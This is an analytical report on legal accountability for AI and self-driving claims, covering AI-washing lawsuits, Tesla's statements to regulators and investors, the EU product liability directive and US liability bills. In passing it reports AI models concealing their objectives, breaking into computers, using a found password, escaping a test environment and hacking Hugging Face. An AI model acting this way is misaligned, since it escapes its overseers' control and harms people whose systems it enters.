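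AI washing means overstating what a company's AI is or does. In *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, Weiner (2026) cites the consulting firm Secretariat's count of 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years. Most accused companies of exaggerating their AI. Weiner defends companies in such cases. Investors file more than 200 securities class actions a year in American federal courts, so AI-related cases make up about one in twenty.

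The clearest cases involve claims about AI that hardly existed. In March 2024 the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with claiming to use AI that they couldn't show they had. One had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor". Together they paid $400,000. Federal prosecutors have also charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that raised more than $40 million, with claiming that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand. The Federal Trade Commission acts for customers rather than investors. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

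Cases about real but disappointing AI are harder. In 2024 a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, accused the data company Innodata of exaggerating how much its business depended on AI. The shares fell 30%. Shareholders then sued, alleging that Innodata was cutting research spending while promoting its AI, and that its AI platform was "rudimentary software". Innodata replied that calling the platform "state-of-the-art" was puffery. The shareholders who sued the Californian software company lost partly because they couldn't name one AI feature that fell short of the company's claims.

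Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware. In a decision reported in May 2026, the state's top business judge, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, ruled on part of a fraud case without waiting for a trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that a company that falsely presents its AI as a working product to attract investment can be liable for fraudulent inducement, which means using a lie to get someone to sign a contract. The ruling most helps investors in private companies, who can't use the strict rules on prospectuses.

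All these cases depend on claims about what a product does now. The makers of the most powerful models are therefore fairly safe from similar cases, since their AI plainly works and their most extravagant claims are about the future. Investors have also sued companies for saying too little about AI. Reddit's shareholders, for example, allege that the company failed to disclose how much Google's AI summaries were reducing its traffic.

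### Whether warnings of danger attract investors

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the AI industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Shares in Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, rose 1.5%, adding roughly $34 billion to its value. In *Why Big Tech pretends AI is dangerous*, Dunn (2023) argued that investors hear such warnings as proof of power. He gave the earlier example of Facebook, whose shares rose 4.5% on the day in 2018 when Mark Zuckerberg faced senators over Cambridge Analytica. Dunn didn't think Facebook had swung any votes, but he thought its advertisers were very attracted to the idea that it could.

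The share prices are weak evidence. A daily rise of 1.5% is ordinary for a technology company, and the American market rose about 1.7% on the day Zuckerberg testified. Investors may also have been relieved that the senators' questions were gentle.

Dunn's argument is stronger when a company that warns of a danger also sells a remedy. SpaceX tells investors that humanity faces "existential threats" while it lives on one planet, and the company sells the rockets that would take people to others. Anthropic presents its IPO as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Ortutay. An investor who believes that dangerous AI is coming anyway might well prefer to invest in the careful company.

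In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety, and tries to sound as normal as possible. If danger sold shares, the company would have emphasized it. Lawyers' caution could explain some of this restraint, but that would also mean the lawyers saw the danger as a problem rather than an attraction.

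Some people also voiced these fears when they had little to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, while the company was preparing its IPO, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He added that current models posed little risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor"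 and raised the question of how the lawyers would word it. The same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he favoured binding rules that might slow every company down, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic has also lost business over its principles. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could lose customers over the dispute. This is good evidence that the company is willing to lose money over some principles, but it lost the money for refusing particular uses of its models, not for talking about extinction.

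Anthropic's record on regulation is harder to interpret. In June 2026 it proposed that the largest developers should have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with power to act (Anthropic, 2026). A company that only wanted to look powerful would have no reason to ask for outside oversight. But a rich company can meet such duties more easily than a poorer rival, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

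Overall, the evidence goes against the claim that companies invented the danger to impress investors. More plausibly, many of their leaders and staff are sincerely afraid, and their fear does the business little harm. Anthropic reached a value of more than a trillion dollars while warning about human extinction. Some recent critics assume that the company means what it says and object to it for that reason. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, accuses it of hastening the apocalypse it claims to be averting, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes how it is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

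The warnings could also make it harder for a company to argue in an injury case that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, if it has told its shareholders in detail how its models conceal their objectives and break into other people's computers. Its lawyers would reply that a general warning about AI doesn't show that the company foresaw a particular injury. That reply would be more convincing about a warning of human extinction than about the account of a model that found and used a password.

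## Tesla: driver assistance for regulators, self-driving for investors

No American agency licenses chatbots, so a judge is often the first official to ask whether a chatbot company's forecasts match its product. Regulators can ask carmakers much sooner. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and issues permits for driverless cars. On a call on 9 March 2021, DMV officials asked a Tesla engineer about chief executive Elon Musk's forecast that the company's cars would reach "Level 5" by the end of the year.

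### The levels of automation

The levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 1 a car can steer or control its speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person can look away until the system signals them to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over within its conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

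The job of watching the road passes from the driver to the car at Level 3. California law treats cars at that level and above as autonomous. Under California DMV rules, a manufacturer needs an approved permit before it can put one on public roads for anything other than testing.

A system's automation level depends on what its maker designed it to do, not on how well it performs. A car that goes a thousand miles without a mistake is still at Level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver who keeps watching the road. This gives a company considerable influence over which rules apply to it.

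### Two accounts in five months

Tesla sold a driver-assistance package called Autopilot and a more expensive one called Full Self-Driving (FSD) Capability. In autumn 2020 it began testing an FSD feature for city streets with employees and a few customers, and the DMV asked what the feature could do. Tesla answered in November that the feature was "not capable of recognizing or responding" to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and several other hazards, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December a Tesla lawyer, Eric Williams, wrote that neither package was "an autonomous system", as Carscoops reported. The Deep Dive also quotes him as saying that Tesla expected no improvement that would let the software do all the driving, so even the finished city-streets feature would stay at Level 2.

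Musk was much more optimistic in public. In an interview that same month, he said he was "extremely confident" that Teslas would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021, according to Ars Technica. On an earnings call on 27 January 2021, he told investors that most of his own drives with the test software needed no intervention. He said he was "highly confident the car will drive itself" more reliably than a human that year (Rev, 2021), and he used this prospect to justify Tesla's market value. Investors had reason to want a justification, because Tesla would have lost money without the emissions credits it sold to other carmakers (Tully, 2021, *Tesla's Q4 results come with a surprising revelation*).

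The engineer on the March call was CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software. According to notes that California DMV (2021) later released, he told officials that Musk's tweet about Level 5 did "not match engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. To reach a higher level, its cars would have to average one or two million miles between driver interventions. The cars in the test had driven about 153,000 miles in total. Tesla said Musk was extrapolating from how fast the software was improving, and couldn't say whether its cars would reach Level 5 that year.

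In their main defence, Tesla's lawyers later told an administrative judge that "capabilities" described what the cars would do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The table shows whether three things Tesla told the DMV contradict Musk's January 2021 forecast to investors.

| What Tesla told the DMV | Same product? | Same time? | Opposing claim about the same property? |
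|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020: the finished city-streets feature will stay at Level 2 | Probably | Roughly | Nearly |
| March 2021: the cars are at Level 2 | Yes | No, March against the end of the year | Yes |
| March 2021: Tesla can't say whether it will reach Level 5 this year | Yes | Yes | No, only less confidence |

The defence explains why Tesla could call its cars Level 2 in March while Musk promised more by December, but it doesn't explain the December letter, which was itself a forecast. That forecast comes very close to contradicting Musk's. On the call, he based his confidence on how quickly the city-streets software was improving, so it is hard to argue that he meant some later feature. He was also justifying the share price with robotaxis, which are worth so much more than ordinary taxis only if nobody has to sit at the wheel. So although a very reliable car can still require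 a watchful driver, it is also hard to argue that Musk was talking only about reliability and the letter only about responsibility.

Tesla also made a claim about the cars it was already selling. From October 2016, it told buyers on its website that every new car had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In January 2025, Musk conceded that many older cars whose owners had bought FSD would need a new computer.

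### The false-advertising case

In July 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers about what its cars could do. According to TimesLIVE (2024), the department sought remedies that could include suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars and making it pay restitution. The department objected to the names of both packages and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, and a five-day hearing followed in July 2025.

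The judge who heard the case concluded that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026), and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The California DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty, as it announced on 16 December in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension.

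Tesla had already renamed its more expensive package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by 17 February 2026, so it kept selling cars without interruption. The penalty the department announced included no money for customers.

Tesla nevertheless sued to overturn the ruling. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use either package without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that it didn't make the car autonomous. Tesla also complained that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor. That complaint is fair, because such evidence doesn't show how many buyers misunderstood. But Tesla needed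 to repeat those statements largely because it had named a product Full Self-Driving.

### Investigations and recalls

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mainly considers whether cars are dangerous. It first investigated Autopilot in 2016, after a driver in Florida died when his Tesla hit a lorry, and closed the case the next year without finding a defect. In a letter asking Tesla for more information, NHTSA (2020) said it had continued to monitor the cars, and referred to their "purported" Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability.

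The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a larger investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because Full Self-Driving (FSD) could break traffic laws at junctions. That December it recalled about two million because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. For both recalls, Tesla sent the cars new software, so owners didn't have to visit a garage.

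NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently contributed. It immediately opened another to check whether the December update had worked. In October it began examining FSD after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA called FSD a "partial automation system", which is close to how Tesla had described it to California four years earlier.

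### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek (2026) noted that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

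Tesla blamed the driver, and with good reason, because McGee wasn't watching the road and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much, citing Musk's public statements as support. No rule stopped Tesla from telling the court that Autopilot was only driver assistance, but the jurors also heard how its chief executive had described it.

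Tesla argued afterwards that the references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies filed a brief that July asking the court to overturn the verdict, partly because they think it would require carmakers to fit features that aren't standard in the industry.

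### The shareholder suits

Shareholders have done worse in court than the crash victims. In 2023 a group sued Tesla and Musk in San Francisco over several years of statements about Autopilot and FSD. A federal judge dismissed their complaint in September 2024. She treated Musk's timetables as forecasts, which the safe harbor protects, and general praise of the cars' safety as puffery. She also found that the shareholders hadn't shown that his more specific claims were false when he made them.

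The notes of the March 2021 call suggest that Tesla's engineers doubted that year's forecast. But their doubts don't prove that Musk knew he was wrong, and Tesla's warnings might have protected the forecast even if he did. A company can therefore miss the same target year after year without committing fraud.

Another group of shareholders sued in Texas in August 2025, after passengers filmed Tesla's new robotaxis making driving errors in Austin and the share price dropped. That month a federal judge in California let FSD buyers sue as a group, partly over the old claim about hardware. Both cases are at least partly about cars that already existed, which makes it harder for Tesla to rely on the protection for forecasts.

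### Where the robotaxis stand

Some Teslas now drive without anyone at the wheel. When shareholders met on 3 December 2026, the robotaxi service was operating in eight cities in Texas and Florida and had covered 10 million driverless miles, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla's safety figures for the service begin on 22 January 2026, almost exactly five years after Musk told investors that the car would drive itself "this year". They list no injuries up to 18 October. This is encouraging, but the figures are Tesla's own, and 10 million miles is too few to judge much about the risk of death, since American driving causes about one death per 80 million miles.

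Musk also told the meeting that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month. The Cybercab is a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely because the software that would let owners do it isn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Permits differ greatly between states. Nevada at first allowed Tesla only 10 cars in Las Vegas, limited to 45 miles an hour and with no airport pickups (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). On 20 August, the state's transport commissioners approved up to 5,000 cars in the first year, still subject to conditions (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*). Musk has named Las Vegas as one of the next places for the Cybercab.

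In California, companies need a separate permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in autonomous cars. Tesla's rivals Waymo and Zoox appear in the commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, but Tesla does not. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* reports that Tesla carries paying passengers around San Francisco Bay with a driver in each car, on the same type of permit as a limousine company. Tesla therefore doesn't have to file the detailed trip data that Waymo does.

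Electrek, which is very critical of Tesla here, also reports that Tesla filed comments with the commission in February 2026 acknowledging that the service used a Level 2 system, but arguing that it should be free to market it with words such as "driverless" and "Robotaxi". If that's right, the conflict is plainer than anything in Musk's forecasts, because a Level 2 system needs a human driver. Tesla could defend "Robotaxi" as a brand name it uses in several states, but "driverless" describes the service itself.

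Tesla would have to do much more testing before it could remove the drivers from its cars in California. Under rules the DMV approved in April 2026, the maker of a passenger car must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and submit a structured case that the car is safe (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). CBT News found that Tesla had reported 562 autonomous test miles in the state since 2016, and none after 2019.

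### What the regulators caught and missed

Tesla gave the DMV a straight answer about Musk's forecast six weeks after he gave the forecast to investors. The DMV could get that answer because Tesla needed its licence and had to keep talking to it. NHTSA got Tesla to change the software in about two million cars without having to prove in court that any one crash was Tesla's fault.

Both agencies were slow. More than seven years passed between the first federal investigation of Autopilot and the recall over inattentive drivers. The DMV took more than four years to rule on advertising that it said dated back to May 2021, and Tesla still uses the words "Full Self-Driving."

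techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* quotes a January 2022 letter in which the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, explained to a state senator why the department had accepted that FSD was at Level 2. Officials had watched demonstrations in which the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". Gordon said they were reviewing the question. This reasoning leaves a gap in the levels, because a car that cannot drive safely on its own is exempt from the permits and test reports required for cars that can. The exemption has some logic, since a person is supposed to be watching the car, although McGee was not doing so.

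DMV officials had no duty to tell Tesla's shareholders what Moore had said, and his answer stayed in a government file until PlainSite, a legal transparency group, requested the records that April. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) reported it in May, more than three months after the earnings call.

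## Proposals to change who pays for harm

People injured by a product, like Tesla's shareholders, often need information from files they can't see, and in much of Europe they have had few ways to get it. New EU rules on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, confirm that software is a product and let courts order companies to hand over relevant evidence. Proposals in the United States differ on whether to make AI companies easier or harder to sue.

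### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member states to count software as a product in their national product liability laws, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The 1985 directive it replaces made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products but left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the new directive, anyone who develops software, including the provider of an AI system, is a manufacturer. Roblox argued in Iowa that it was exempt because people can use it for free. That argument would fail under the directive, which covers free products that a company supplies in the course of business. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

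A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court must consider how the company presented the product, whether it can keep learning after release, and how people could be expected to use it. Expected use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A manufacturer can't make a dangerous product safe just by listing its dangers, and no contract can limit what it owes an injured person. Under these rules, OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine broke its terms would therefore be a much weaker defence, and Microsoft's $10 limit would have no effect.

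The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), claimants will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. The directive excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination, and only individuals can claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will have to pay if a defect in the agent injures someone, but not if the defect only causes them to lose savings.

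### One injury under the old and new rules

Suppose a Californian company launches a free health assistant in Germany in January 2027 and updates it in March. In April the assistant tells a woman in Munich to take twice her prescribed dose of a blood thinner, and she spends two weeks in hospital with internal bleeding. The company's terms describe the assistant as entertainment. The table compares her claim under the new rules with what it would have been under the 1985 directive.

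| Obstacle | 1985 rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant a product? | Disputed for software supplied online | Yes, even though it is free |
| Getting the company's test records | Left to national procedure, often very limited | Court orders disclosure if her claim is plausible |
| Proving the defect and its effect | She must prove both | She must prove both, but the court can presume either one |
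| The fault arrived with the March update | A complete defence if that is probable | No defence, because the company controls the updates |
| The entertainment disclaimer | Cannot exclude liability | Cannot exclude liability |
| The company is in California | She can also sue the importer | She can also sue the importer or the company's EU representative |

Her chat history and hospital records should be enough to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose its tests of the update and any similar complaints, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can also protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical evidence in a form she can understand. The court will presume that the assistant was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, or if she shows that the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of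 injury.

Suppose the records show that dosing errors rose after the update, but nobody can explain why the model gave this particular answer. If the technology makes full proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that the assistant was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of her bleeding. The company can still rebut the presumption, for example by proving that another medicine caused the bleeding.

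The company's best defence may be that it supplied information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian woman who left grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours because a newspaper column said hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, much as an American court had held about a mushroom guide. The company could compare its chatbot's answer to that column. But the directive's examples of information, such as e-books and media files, have already been written or recorded, while the chatbot composed its answer by running a program that the directive treats as a product. The reading that favours the person suing the company therefore seems better, though judges will have to confirm it.

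The company could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence may matter a great deal for AI, because even experts can't fully inspect a large model. It would probably fail here, since ordinary testing can find dosing errors. The court could reduce her compensation if she had been negligent, perhaps by not following the correct dose printed on the box.

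If the company had launched the assistant in 2025, the old rules would normally apply, but an update that substantially modifies a product legally makes it a new one. Unless other safety rules set a different test, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the company's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also change or increase the danger. AI companies often replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year, so lawyers will probably argue about which replacements count. The directive doesn't require companies to issue updates, but a company that could have supplied a necessary safety update can't escape liability on the grounds that the product was safe when first released.

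### Which countries are ready

The 27 member states have until 9 December to pass their national laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports.

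Other countries will be late in adopting the EU's new product liability rules. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on its draft on 12 November, but the government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Sweden's planned law would start on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). The EU also got the rules' starting date wrong by a day, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it so that the rules cover products released on 9 December.

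These delays matter because a directive binds governments, and a person generally can't enforce it against a company until a national law implements it. A woman injured in Vienna by the same assistant might therefore have to rely on the old Austrian law. Austrian courts would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they could, and she might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for its delay.

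National laws will still differ somewhat after every state has implemented the directive. Reed Smith notes that Finland won't allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden also proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions, though the directive may not permit that wording.

### Harm before a product is released

A manufacturer isn't liable under the directive if it never put the product on the market or into service. If an unreleased model escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, and deleted somebody's family photographs, the owner would have to sue under ordinary national law, which usually means proving that the developer was careless.

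In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) also discusses gaps in the rules with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member.

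Kokalari's answer addresses safety but not compensation. The Commission can fine a developer under the AI Act, but the owner of the photographs would receive none of the money. A new liability law would help the owner most if it covered unreleased models, since the product liability directive already covers most physical injuries caused by released ones.

### American proposals to make developers pay

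American courts disagree about whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question nationally. Under the bill, an injured person could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking a specific promise about the system. The developer could also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Businesses that use AI would be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

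The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to take away these rights. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational damage, which the EU left out of its directive. State and federal attorneys general could also sue, and states could pass stronger laws. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

California has already made a smaller change. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That rules out the defence that a Canadian tribunal thought Air Canada was making. A defendant can still dispute causation, deny that the harm was foreseeable, or blame someone else. The law creates no new duty, so the plaintiff still needs a valid claim, and in a negligence case they must prove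 that the defendant was careless. The law may become more useful as AI agents do more without instructions.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a much larger change in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and using advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A developer would be liable for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, even if it had been careful and nobody could identify a defect. He argues that a careful company may still create a serious risk because nobody knows how to make the system safe. Having to pay for the harm anyway would give the company a reason to look for new precautions, delay a release or not build the system.

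Strict liability doesn't fully solve the problem of disasters that cost more than a company can pay. Weil proposes making the company pay in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct, but he would allow them without any of these. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

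Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $100 trillion of damage. The average cost of that risk is $1 billion. If the company and its insurers could pay at most $500 billion, the company's average liability is only $5 million, and everybody else bears the other $995 million. Suppose the same weaknesses are also expected to cause ten smaller accidents, each doing $20 million of damage. Weil's approach would spread the $995 million over these ten cases, adding nearly $100 million in punitive damages to the $20 million of ordinary compensation in each.

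Suppose the company could halve both risks with a safety programme that costs $300 million. Under ordinary compensation, the programme would save the company only about $100 million, so the company would lose money by being safer. With the punitive damages, the programme would save about $600 million and be worth buying.

Punitive damages for small accidents help prevent a disaster only if the precautions that prevent those accidents also make the disaster less likely. Otherwise the company could fix the faults that cause small accidents and ignore the ones that could cause a disaster. Weil would therefore concentrate punitive damages on cases where the same precautions reduce both risks.

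The harder problem is choosing the probability. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, the punitive damages in the example would be about a tenth as large, and experts' estimates for AI differ by far more than a factor of ten. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that a jury can't use them to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the case. The award in the example is about five times the compensation, but punishing a company for a disaster that hasn't happened would still invite a constitutional challenge. A 2025 Rhode Island bill included part of Weil's proposal, strict liability for harm to people who weren't using the system, but it didn't pass that year.

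### Proposals to limit liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers of AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how it trained and tested the system, what the system was designed to do, and how it could fail. A developer that acted recklessly or committed fraud would lose the protection. Congress hasn't passed this bill either, and it faces the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

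The case for the RISE Act is that a doctor is trained to question a machine's advice and is already liable for malpractice. The information developers disclose under the Act would also help doctors decide which systems to trust. But if a doctor reasonably relies on a system with a hidden defect, the patient might receive no compensation, because the doctor was careful and the developer is immune. Mullainathan's proposal to make the hospital liable would avoid that result.

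The Illinois bill SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their most advanced models. These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would be protected if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI backed the bill, arguing for consistent rules instead of laws that vary by state, while Anthropic opposed it. The bill has not become law.

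Supporters can reasonably say that a developer shouldn't go bankrupt because a criminal misused its model despite sensible safeguards. But the bill would also excuse ordinary carelessness when it does the most damage. The shield would matter most for disasters that a large developer could afford to pay for. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could compensate the victims of a $5 billion accident, but couldn't pay for most of a $100 trillion one even without the shield.

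After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. This was a change of emphasis for OpenAI, which had supported the Illinois shield months earlier. The two positions could be compatible, because a framework could set a standard and still protect companies that met it. But they would conflict if the framework made OpenAI pay for a billion-dollar cyberattack caused by its carelessness, which the Illinois bill would have excused.

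Federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, could limit liability nationwide because most American injury law is state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress left a similar measure out of that year's defence bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Congress had not enacted general pre-emption of state AI law by early December 2026, so AB 316 and state injury law remained in force.

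Whether injured people could still sue would depend on the wording of any pre-emption law. A rule against states penalizing AI companies for other people's crimes could block the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, if a court counted damages as a penalty. It probably wouldn't block the Raines' claim over their son's suicide. Congress could also override state safety statutes without blocking injury lawsuits.

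Companies can fairly complain about being told to design one product in fifty different ways. Federal law already protects makers of some high-risk medical devices from many state injury claims, but only after the Food and Drug Administration has examined evidence that the device is safe. If Congress blocked injury claims against AI developers without requiring a comparable examination, developers would be protected on much better terms than device makers.

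### What lawsuits can and can't do

Liability could make chatbots less useful. A developer pays when a medical answer injures someone but earns little extra when an answer saves a life, so it may refuse all medical questions. In the United States, companies would also raise a free speech objection. Since 1974, the Supreme Court has required some fault before a speaker is liable for defamation, and companies would argue that strict liability for a chatbot's words violates the same principle. A law aimed at missing age checks or unsafe control of a medical device would be easier to defend than one that made companies pay for every false statement.

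One large judgment threatens a small developer more than it threatens Google, and in late 2025 some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies. The EU lets a company that builds a small firm's software into its own product agree not to recover its losses from that firm, but an injured person can still sue both. That seems fairer than excusing small developers from paying victims, since an injury is just as bad for the victim when a small developer caused it. Disclosure is another expense, and one submission to the German Bundestag included a request for trade secret protection and a warning against excessive record-keeping.

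The EU's presumptions make causation easier to prove when the difficulty is technical, as with the wrong dose. They may help less in a suicide case, where a court also has to consider the person's illness, family life and other circumstances. They would help very little if nobody could tell which of several models had helped a terrorist design a virus. Lowering the standard of proof further would compensate more victims, but it would also make companies pay for more injuries they didn't cause.

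Compensation cannot bring back the dead, so Weil's proposal is designed to influence the company before a catastrophe happens. But it depends on smaller accidents coming first. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, no court will have had a chance to award damages for the risk. Compulsory insurance could act earlier, because an insurer would examine the developer before selling it a policy. Insurers may still be unable to cover the worst accidents, as Anthropic has warned. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. It required reactor operators to have financial cover and capped their total liability, but operators also needed a licence.

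## Proposals to hold companies to their own statements

Courts and regulators can also hold a company to its statements, even if its product has injured no one. Several narrow rules in American law make it risky for a company to make incompatible statements to different audiences, though no general rule requires it to tell every audience the same thing. Recent state laws make incompatible statements easier to find.

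### Official records as a yardstick

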